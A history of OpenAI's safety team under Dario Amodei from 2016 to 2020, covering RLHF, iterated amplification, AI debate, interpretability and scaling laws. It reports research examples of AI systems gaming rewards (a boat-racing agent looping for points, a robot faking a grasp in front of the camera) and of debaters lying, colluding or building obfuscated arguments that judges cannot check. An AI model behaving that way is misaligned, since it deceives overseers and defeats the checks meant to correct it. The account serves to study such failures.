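# OpenAI's safety team under Dario Amodei, 2016–2020

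## How the team was formed, 2015–2017

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco. Dario Amodei, a physicist who had turned to machine learning, joined in the middle of 2016 and built its first team of AI safety researchers. The team trained AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, studied how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves, and later helped build the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Around the end of 2020, Amodei and many of his colleagues left to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's chief rivals.

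OpenAI's long-term aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of its founders, later defined as "automated systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Safety is broader and also covers problems such as the deliberate misuse of a system that works as designed.

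### The nonprofit and its promises

OpenAI (2015) announced its founding as a nonprofit that would seek to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, who ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Sutskever came from Google as research director, and Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, became chief technology officer. The donors committed $1 billion, but the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years.

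OpenAI said little about safety in the announcement. It warned that human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly", but set out no plan for safety research. It focused instead on openness, saying it would encourage its researchers to publish, would share any patents, and would spread AI as widely and evenly as it could.

In private the founders were more specific. Their emails, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, show that Altman told Musk in June 2015 that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In November he proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. The founders were also less committed to openness than they appeared. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that open-sourcing AI could make the world less safe, and Sutskever replied to his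 fellow founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment.

### Recruiting Amodei

Amodei had studied biophysics at Princeton and helped lead a speech-recognition project at the Chinese company Baidu, then joined Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI* lists him as a guest at a dinner Altman arranged in Menlo Park around July 2015 to discuss starting a laboratory. Brockman dates the dinner to August and names only Musk, Altman, Sutskever and himself, along with "a handful of others". Altman also courted Amodei at a one-on-one dinner in an Indian restaurant. In private notes that became public in 2026, Amodei wrote that Altman's goal was a lab that would focus on safety, "maybe not right away, but as soon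 as it can be".

Amodei did not join OpenAI's founding team. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin report in a 2026 Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by To Vima, that Brockman tried unsuccessfully to recruit Amodei and one of his housemates for the launch.

Amodei lived in a house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco with his sister Daniela, who worked at Stripe, and her partner, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism. That movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and it took the dangers of AI seriously early on. Brockman knew Daniela from Stripe and often visited the house.

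According to Hagey and Jin, Brockman, Amodei and Karnofsky argued in early 2016 about what to tell the public. Brockman thought that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers owed all 300 million Americans an explanation of what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted that it was wise to publicize the most bullish expectations, and Amodei said the speed of AI progress was so sensitive that it would be better to tell the government first. Brockman came away believing that the other two did not want the public to know, and years later he decided that the exchange had exposed a core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. The disagreement, as described, was about whom to tell first and how much to publicize. One conversation is weak evidence of a core difference, especially since people recalled it for reporters ten years later, when the two companies were openly at odds.

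Amodei joined OpenAI around July 2016, he told Robert Wiblin (2017) in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He said he had found talented researchers there and "a good environment in which to think about safety" alongside AI research already under way. OpenAI introduced him in a staff announcement that, according to Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*, reached the forum Hacker News on 16 August. The announcement also welcomed Jack Clark, a technology journalist who would handle strategy and communications. It described Amodei as a lead author of the speech system Deep Speech 2 and a main co-author of a new paper on accidents in machine learning, but did not mention a safety team.

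### The starting agenda

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) appeared in June 2016, while Amodei was still at Google Brain. He told Wiblin that he wrote it because people who worried about powerful AI discussed utility functions and incentives too abstractly for machine-learning researchers to test their ideas. He said those researchers largely took "AI safety" to mean a fear that AIs would malevolently attack their creators, or worried that any talk of safety would feed that fear.

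Amodei's concern came from speech recognition. A network trained on 10,000 hours of American speech would transcribe Americans perfectly but do terribly on a British or Indian accent, with no warning that anything had changed. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Chris Olah (2016) made a similar complaint on Google's behalf, that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been "very hypothetical and speculative".

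The paper is about accidents, meaning cases where a system designed for some task does unexpected harm. Amodei and his colleagues sorted accidents by where the design went wrong and illustrated each type with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

Sometimes the designer writes down the wrong objective, so that a system which maximises it perfectly still does harm. The paper describes two ways for this to happen:

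- Negative side effects arise when an objective covers one task and is indifferent to everything else. The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking is finding an easy way to score well that defeats the purpose. A robot rewarded for an office free of messes might switch off its own vision, cover the messes up, or hide from people who could point out new ones.

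Scalable oversight is the problem of getting a system to behave well between checks when the designer knows the right objective but it is impractical to check often. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but set aside a stray phone, and it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything.

And sometimes the objective is fine and the learning goes wrong:

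- Safe exploration means trying things out without trying anything disastrous. The robot may experiment with ways of mopping, but should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Robustness to distributional shift means coping with conditions that differ from those in training. Strategies that the robot learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

The paper suggested approaches and experiments, and showed how easily the obvious fixes fail. To limit side effects, for example, one could penalise the robot for the distance d(s_i, s_0) between the present state of the world, s_i, and some initial state, s_0. But that robot would resist every change, including changes that people make. A better version compares the future under the robot's actual behaviour with the future if it had done nothing, so that it is penalised only for changes it causes. Yet doing nothing can be harmful,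 for instance if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

Another idea was to penalise "empowerment", the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible actions and its future state. This partly captures influence, but it measures the precision of an agent's control rather than the size of its impact. A button that cuts power to a million houses counts for at most one bit, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone.

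OpenAI soon encountered a real case of reward hacking. Amodei had worked on Universe, a platform on which AI agents learned to play browser games, and hoped to use it as a test bed for safety. One boat-racing game awarded points for hitting targets along the course. He told Wiblin that an agent could loop around a small lagoon full of targets and collect points indefinitely without finishing the race, which was the correct solution under the game's rules.

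Amodei was betting more broadly that problems like these exist in weak systems and continue into powerful ones. A photo tagger that fails on faces unlike those in its training data shows an early form of the trouble an AGI might cause if its developers trained it in simulation and then used it in the real world. Researchers could study the early form by experiment and update their methods as systems improved. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, the blogger jefftk (2017) recorded the same view, that the most valuable safety research also helped with present-day problems and could be done like any other machine learning research.

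Most colleagues at OpenAI thought safety was worth considering, Amodei told Wiblin, but many doubted that anyone could do useful work on it yet, and some saw the work as ordinary machine learning with no clear connection to AGI. He granted that they might be right, and that very powerful systems would almost certainly bring new problems he could not yet identify. But he argued that the work risked little, since it would still be decent machine learning if it proved irrelevant, and the head start would matter a great deal if it proved relevant. This argument seems right as far as it goes, but it doesn't address the possibility that methods which work on weak systems create false confidence about strong ones.

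He also did not think catastrophe was likely. He rejected the claim, which he associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that disaster was the default outcome, and he thought there was perhaps a better than even chance that making AGI safe would be manageable. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is worth having even if the smoke comes from a barbecue.

### The first researchers

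"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors. John Schulman, a founding member of OpenAI, was already there when the paper came out, and Dario Amodei joined within weeks. Chris Olah was still at Google in mid-2017 and moved to OpenAI later. The paper lists Dan Mané at Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley.

Christiano was at OpenAI in some capacity before Amodei, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) dates his time there from 2017 to 2021. Brockman welcomed him in a *Team update* from May 2016 as a Berkeley doctoral student who had "written extensively" about AI safety. OpenAI's *Team update* of January 2017 lists him among former interns who had joined full-time, which fits the Axios dates. The Axios article also reports his return in September 2026 as a director of the foundation that oversees the company.

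The January notice also announced the hiring of Tom Brown, an engineer who had co-founded the social startup Grouper, and gave OpenAI's total staff as 45. None of these notices gives the size of the safety team. The first figure is from July 2017, when OpenAI had about 55 people and Amodei told Wiblin that the safety team was "so far, myself and Paul Christiano", with a third person due in a few weeks. Later in the same conversation, he said "three or four" people were doing technical safety work. The higher figure may include collaborators such as Brown, who had just worked with Amodei and Christiano on a paper about learning goals from human preferences. The third person, whom Amodei did not name, may have been Geoffrey Irving, who also came from Google Brain in 2017 and went on to lead the team's work on debate between AI systems.

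By November 2017, Amodei had the title "Team Lead for Safety Research at OpenAI", according to the TWIML AI Podcast episode *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017).

### Open Philanthropy's grant

In March 2017 the team's friends at Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, careful study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

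OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and the funder responded with this larger proposal. It reasoned that safety work would need to be based inside the few organisations at the frontier of AI, and it judged OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, to be the best candidates. It thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. The funder expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from what the money paid for. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, but said it no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

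Open Philanthropy disclosed at the bottom of the page that Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky (2016) had already said that four of the authors were friends and advisors of the organisation in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a post praising the paper of the same name.

The funder's disclosure does not show whether the ties affected its decision. The funder wrote that it chose OpenAI and DeepMind "in large part" because of the views of its technical advisors, two of whom worked for OpenAI. It did not say whether either man had advised on this grant, and it did not mention any recusal.

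The blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, criticised the exchange of a grant for a board seat. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting something else for the board seat, most obviously an endorsement of its standing as a safety organisation. Open Philanthropy had already addressed the grant's size, saying that it was willing to spend heavily on a relatively small chance of very large impact and that OpenAI had enough other income not to depend on the grant. Hoffman and Open Philanthropy disagreed less about legitimacy than it might seem, since Open Philanthropy openly hoped that a close partnership would raise the standing of safety research, but they disagreed about which organisation would end up influencing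 the other.

Karnofsky later defended the seat as a way to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. He acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has done net harm by speeding up AI, and he agreed that faster progress is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time to prepare.

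## The first research programme, 2017–2019

In its first large project, the safety team tried to avoid faulty rewards like the one in the boat race by letting an agent learn its goal from people. Amodei and Christiano worked on the project with Tom Brown and three researchers at DeepMind.

### Learning goals from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Usually a programmer writes the rule that hands out the reward, but some goals, such as a good backflip, are easy to recognise and hard to write down as a rule. Having a person score the agent's behaviour instead is often impractical, because an agent may need thousands of hours of practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer,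 and used it for nearly all of the scoring. Researchers now call the approach reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie, or says that they can't compare them.
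3. A training algorithm adjusts the reward model to fit all the judgements so far.

The link between rewards and choices is a formula that resembles the rating system in chess:

P(person prefers A to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

R_A and R_B are the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips, and the probability that the person prefers clip A depends only on the difference between them. Equal totals give a probability of 50%. If A's total is higher by 1, the probability is 2.718 / 3.718, or about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice, so it changes the model most when that probability was low. With a 73% prediction for A, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B.

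People also make mistakes when the right choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%. They usually trained three reward models and asked people about the clips for which the models' predictions differed most. This was a crude way to choose questions, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

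The showpiece was a simulated one-legged robot that learned from about 900 comparisons to do a backflip, land upright and repeat the move. The comparisons took a person less than an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. The team also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, but the resulting flip was much less elegant, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

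Most of the experiments used tasks with a known reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the agents learned a good deal in most games but often fell short of those trained on the true reward. In the driving game Enduro they did better than those trained on the true reward, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, whereas an agent exploring at random seldom passed a car. Feedback covered less than 1% of the agents' experience. The researchers estimated that about 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

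These results were good evidence that the method could work with little human feedback, but weaker evidence of its reliability. Each result with real human feedback came from a single run. The researchers gave the feedback themselves for two of the robotics tasks and for the new behaviours, including the backflip.

The agent trained on human feedback never beat the first level of Qbert, a game about hopping around a pyramid, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent changes.

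Continued feedback doesn't help if the person can't see what is wrong. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping. The team fixed this by adding lines that helped people judge depth, but there is no equally simple fix when the task is too hard for people to judge. Members of the team later applied preference training to language models, where this problem matters more.

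### Iterated amplification

In 2018 the team published two proposals for scalable oversight of tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. One was iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) set out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. Their example was a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. A person's snap judgement may be poor, and waiting ten years to see how the design works out is too slow for training.

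In amplification, a person splits the hard question into easier ones, such as which design serves more people, what each design costs, and what could go wrong. Separate copies of an AI assistant answer these, and the person combines the answers. The assistant then learns to give the combined answer directly. This improves the assistant slightly, so a person working with several copies of it can take on slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

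At first the assistant answers at random, and the person handles the easiest questions alone. If all goes well, the assistant eventually approximates an enormous team of copies of the person. No outside reward defines a good answer. The person's values affect the result through how they split questions and weigh the answers, for instance when they decide how much disruption a cheaper railway is worth.

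Christiano and colleagues ran the experiments on five algorithmic puzzles rather than transit systems, and a hand-written program took the person's role. In one puzzle, the assistant received a rule for rearranging up to 64 items and had to find where an item would be after up to 63 applications of the rule. The program split each question into two. To find an item's place after 40 applications, it had the assistant find the item's place after 20, then the place of an item starting from there after 20 more. Another puzzle was to find the shortest route between two points in a network.

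The assistant learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a network trained directly on the correct answers, though it needed about twice the computation per question. It called on the program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per puzzle, while direct training used tens of millions of correct answers. Learning how to break up a problem can therefore take far fewer examples than learning its solution directly.

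The researchers chose puzzles they already knew how to break up, and acknowledged that the experiments "don't shed any light" on whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks. They still thought that many real tasks would decompose well enough. The split need not be efficient, because the assistant can learn from ten copies of itself even if together they do only 10% better than one. The copies can also work one after another when a task is hard to do in parallel, and they have no office politics. Human organisations have all these handicaps and still often outperform individuals.

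This argument is reasonable for a single round of training but weaker for the whole scheme, which requires the small gains to accumulate over many rounds without the errors accumulating too.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei came upon the other proposal while trying to understand amplification better. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), they proposed training two AI agents to argue in a zero-sum game in front of a human judge. Both agents see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

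Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. The Alaska agent objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali agent replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would cover many factors, such as weather and cost, but the debate follows only the line of argument that the agents consider decisive. If both agents are strong debaters, the outcome of that line is evidence about all the others, much as an amateur can learn from one game between two Go masters which of them is probably better.

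The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty is the best strategy, and training by self-play should find it. The agents would debate during training, and afterwards people could use their answers without a debate. The judge also doesn't have to think of the right subquestions, as a person must in amplification, because the opponent has every reason to find the weak spot.

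Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is in NP if a computer, given suitable evidence, can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time. They compared learning from human demonstrations to P, and learning from human judgements, as with the backflip, to NP.

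A debate adds a challenger. In a debate of two statements, the first agent wins if it can make a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge still says yes. Longer debates alternate in the same way:

there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes

Here q is the question and H is a judge that runs in polynomial time. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the size of the question, these debates can settle every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and researchers believe it is far larger than NP.

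Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below a million, and gives a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong and the two counts add up to it, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to check that the counts add up in each round and whether that one number is prime.

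The theorem assumes agents with unlimited computing power and a judge who never errs, and Irving and colleagues presented it only as an analogy. They also ran a small experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two agents saw a digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a neural network that could see nothing else. One agent argued for the true label and the other for a false one. They could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them.

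| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Debate, liar free to change its claim | Debate, liar commits to one claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate made the judge much more accurate, and most of the gain depended on making the lying agent stick to one answer. The lies that still succeeded were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because agents could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit's strokes. An honest agent therefore couldn't point to the empty space where an 8 would have had a line. The experiment provides little evidence about persuasion in words, because the agents were search programs with full access to the judge, and the judge was a neural network that could not be flattered.

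### Would the honest debater win?

Irving and colleagues themselves listed many reasons that debate might fail. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, so a false opening statement that fits the judge's beliefs might be impossible to correct. They suggested research into majority votes, selecting or training better judges, and limiting debate to questions that people judge well. Nobody had yet tried these ideas with debate.

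A judge might also fail to understand the argument, for example in a debate over an error in a proof thousands of pages long. "AI safety via debate" argued that the debaters could narrow the dispute to one logical step, which a judge might be able to check without knowing what all the words meant. The paper anticipated that this answer would leave readers uneasy. It expressed the hope that a debate too hard for its judge would end with the agents admitting ignorance, since "successful lies could be disastrous".

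Many real questions depend on a lot of weak evidence taken together, and a method that follows one line of argument handles them poorly. One debater could summarise the evidence and the other could attack any part of the summary. The authors thought this would work when the pieces of evidence combine simply, as in a sum, but weren't sure that it would otherwise.

Irving and colleagues agreed that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounded dangerously like training it to deceive. But they found that rewarding both agents for honesty, the obvious remedy, made things worse. The trainers have no independent test of honesty, so the agents could collude on a consistent lie. Only an opponent who gains by exposing the lie protects the judge. They also pointed out that neither agent has to defend a falsehood, since both may give the same answer.

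Other researchers took up the theory. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) modelled debate formally to study whether and when it favours honesty. In the original theorem, the honest debater might have to simulate an exponential number of steps, which no real system can do. Irving returned to this gap after moving to DeepMind. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed versions of debate in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one who can use exponentially many.

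### People in place of machines

Theory could not show whether people judge debates well enough, and in 2018 language models were too weak to hold a real debate. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at OpenAI, proposed having people play the debaters as well as the judge. The experiment would then need no machine learning, but it would need researchers who knew how to study human reasoning, and most AI safety researchers didn't.

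Irving and Askell thought that debate might help a good enough judge reach conclusions well beyond their unaided ability, while a judge below some threshold might reward agents for exploiting the judge's biases. Nobody knew whether people were above or below that threshold. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur "superforecasters" who had beaten many professionals at predicting world events.

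The researchers' own trials showed how much the format mattered. In an informal game, two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel to the judge. The honest player usually won. But a judge could spoil the test by asking both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which is hard for a human liar and might be easy for an AI. In a debate about theoretical computer science, a lay judge who was present throughout misunderstood the question, the honest expert didn't notice, and the judge chose the liar as the winner. The researchers let a judge ask questions during the next debate.

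OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) announced that the company was hiring social scientists full time, and several of its researchers had helped organise a workshop on the subject at Stanford. By the second half of 2019, OpenAI had a team called "Reflection-Humans" running debates between people. The team's main researchers were Christiano, Irving, Long Ouyang and Beth Barnes. Barnes had come from DeepMind, where she was research assistant to the chief scientist, according to the podcast AXRP (2021).

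The team's debaters argued over short, tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues set a target of more than 90% correct verdicts from judges who had at most ten minutes. They first planned to collect many verdicts from online workers but worried that the workers rushed. Debates still failed when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, steered attention away from their weak points, and later claimed to have meant whatever was convenient.

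The researchers answered with stricter rules. Each round now focused on one disputed claim from the round before. To stop debaters from changing their meaning, the rules also let them cross-examine a "copy" of their opponent from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew which claim would be attacked. A teammate could play the copy. A liar had to commit to every detail in advance or risk contradicting themselves. Cross-examination seemed to help in practice, and in theory it extended debate beyond PSPACE to the complexity class NEXP.

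One problem remained in late 2020, when Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. In their simplified example, the debate is about a huge number that is known not to be prime. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X, and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding the factors. The honest debater can only insist that there's an error somewhere, which a liar would also say about a sound argument.

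Barnes and Christiano found that they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They had no fix and thought the problem might also limit amplification. The finding was the most important result of the human experiments because it undercut the hope that people could trust an argument of any length if each step was simple enough to check.

Research on debate continues. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a 2025 protocol aimed at obfuscated arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists the problems that researchers must still solve before debate could justify trusting an AI research agent. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) revisits the old worry about bias. In recursive debates, the debaters break a hard problem into simpler ones, which is the central idea of amplification.

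### Olah and interpretability

Preference training, amplification and debate all evaluate a system by what it does or says. Interpretability researchers instead try to work out what the parts of a neural network compute. Chris Olah joined OpenAI in 2018 and built a team to work on this.

The team's best-known work from this period is a series of articles called "Circuits". In the first article, *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* (2020), Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues argued that researchers could understand a network in detail by studying individual neurons and the connections between them. They mainly studied InceptionV1, a Google network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. It processes an image in layers, and each neuron responds to some pattern in the previous layer.

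One neuron in the middle of the network detects cars. To find out what a neuron responds to, the researchers generated images that excited it as strongly as possible and looked at photographs that did the same. They then read the connections that feed it. A positive connection excites the neuron and a negative one inhibits it, and because the network handles images as grids, each connection has a position. Three neurons in the layer before do much of the work:

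- A window detector excites the car neuron when the windows are at the top of its field of view, and inhibits it when they are at the bottom.
- A wheel detector does the reverse, exciting it at the bottom and inhibiting it at the top.
- A detector for car bodies excites it, most strongly at the bottom.

The car neuron therefore responds most to windows above a car body with wheels underneath. The network learned this description of a car from labelled photographs, and the researchers could read it from the connection strengths.

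In the next layer, the network spreads its information about cars across several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping a neuron just for cars. Olah and colleagues suggested that this saves neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same spot, so later layers can usually distinguish them. But someone who examined only those neurons might label them dog detectors and miss that they also carry information about cars. The researchers considered neurons that respond to several unrelated things a major obstacle to understanding whole networks in this way.

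## Language models and Amodei's rise to vice president of research, 2018–2020

While his colleagues worked on amplification, debate and interpretability, Amodei took charge of more and more research outside safety, especially language models. By the end of 2019 he was one of the two people who set OpenAI's research direction.

### Amodei's titles and powers

A copy of Amodei's CV on Lessie, a professional profile site, lists three posts at OpenAI: team lead for AI safety and research director, both undated, and vice president of research from December 2019 to December 2020. He was still team lead in November 2017. Hagey and Jin, writing in To Vima, describe him as research director during a dispute, apparently in 2018, over the language project.

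Amodei asked for the last promotion. Altman agreed, and told the board in a November 2019 email that Amodei would report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. Altman added that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on".

Amodei's job covered OpenAI's research as a whole, including safety. According to the CV, he was "one of two people" who set the company's overall research direction, and he wrote its annual research roadmap. The other was Sutskever, whom OpenAI (2020) called Amodei's "co-leader" when it announced Amodei's departure.

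Accounts differ on whether Amodei still led the safety team in 2019. The sequence of titles suggests that he had handed it over by then, and OpenAI's announcement credits him with GPT-2, GPT-3 and research direction but not with leading safety work. In the CV's entry for his time as vice president, however, he says that he had built and was leading several teams on long-term safety. The biography on Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Dario Amodei* page has nearly the same wording, so it is probably not independent evidence. These accounts are compatible if Amodei stopped running one team in about 2018 and then supervised several, each with its own lead. The records of the individual teams are consistent with this explanation.

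### The "Big Blob of Compute"

Amodei's theory of AI progress made large models central to safety as well as to capabilities. He set it out in an internal memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which Kevin Roose reported on for The Atlantic in September 2026. According to a Chinese summary of Roose's account by 龙, *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, the memo was 26 pages long and its main claim was that machine intelligence is essentially a function of scale.

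On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei dated the memo to 2017 but also said that GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, had just come out, which happened in June 2018. He compared the memo to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, which he remembered coming out a couple of years after the memo, so his recollections don't settle the date. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, lists seven factors that matter in the hypothesis, starting with computing power, data quantity, and data quality and distribution.

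According to the summary of Roose's account, the memo pushed OpenAI towards large language models. Amodei said the memo wasn't specifically about language models, and that people at the time were also pursuing robotics, reasoning as a separate problem, and game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning.

If the hypothesis was right, the first dangerous systems would be larger versions of systems that researchers could already build, so safety researchers would learn most by working with the largest models available. Language models also appealed to the team because amplification and debate both require an AI that can discuss a question with a person.

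### Scaling laws

The memo made a general argument about scale, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) measured the effect of scale on language models. Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University who also worked at OpenAI, led the research with Sam McCandlish, and Amodei "provided guidance throughout the project".

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Kaplan and McCandlish's team trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. When neither data nor training time held a model back, its loss followed a power law:

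L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary and word positions, and N_c is a constant of about 88 trillion. Similar formulas hold for the amount of data and for computing power, if nothing else is the bottleneck.

| What increases tenfold | Exponent | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% lower |
| Training data | 0.095 | 20% lower |
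| Computing power, divided in the best way | 0.050 | 11% lower |

The first row comes from 10^−0.076, which is 0.84. Each further tenfold increase in parameters cuts the remaining loss by another 16%. Halving the loss by adding parameters alone would take about 9,000 times as many. Because the returns diminish predictably, a laboratory could estimate how well a much larger model would perform before paying to train it.

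The formula predicts a loss of about 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2, which is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of 10%. For a model with 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, it predicts a loss of 1.60, equivalent to a probability of 20%. The second prediction is an extrapolation, since GPT-3 is more than a hundred times larger than the largest model in the study. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend weakening, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

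"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also reported that a network's shape mattered very little. A 6-layer model came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. This was good evidence that scale matters more than clever architecture, at least within one family of networks and for one measure of performance. Loss does not directly measure what a model can do or whether it will do what people want.

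Kaplan and colleagues advised using extra compute mostly to train larger models, with parameters growing as the 0.73 power of compute. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training more than 400 models, they found that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks.

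*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier error to extrapolating from the early stages of training runs instead of finished runs. The revised rule of thumb is about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had only one or two. That rule minimises the loss for a given training budget, but developers who want a model that is cheap to run may train a smaller one on far more data.

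### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher outside the safety team, laid the groundwork for the GPT series. He led the language project with Daniela Amodei, who had come to OpenAI from Stripe, according to To Vima. Radford was the first author of the 2019 paper on GPT-2, and Dario Amodei and Sutskever were among his co-authors. Dario Amodei led the efforts to build GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to his CV and the biography on his website. OpenAI's farewell announcement credits him more modestly with "collaborating with the team". He clearly directed much of the work, but the safety team did not start it.

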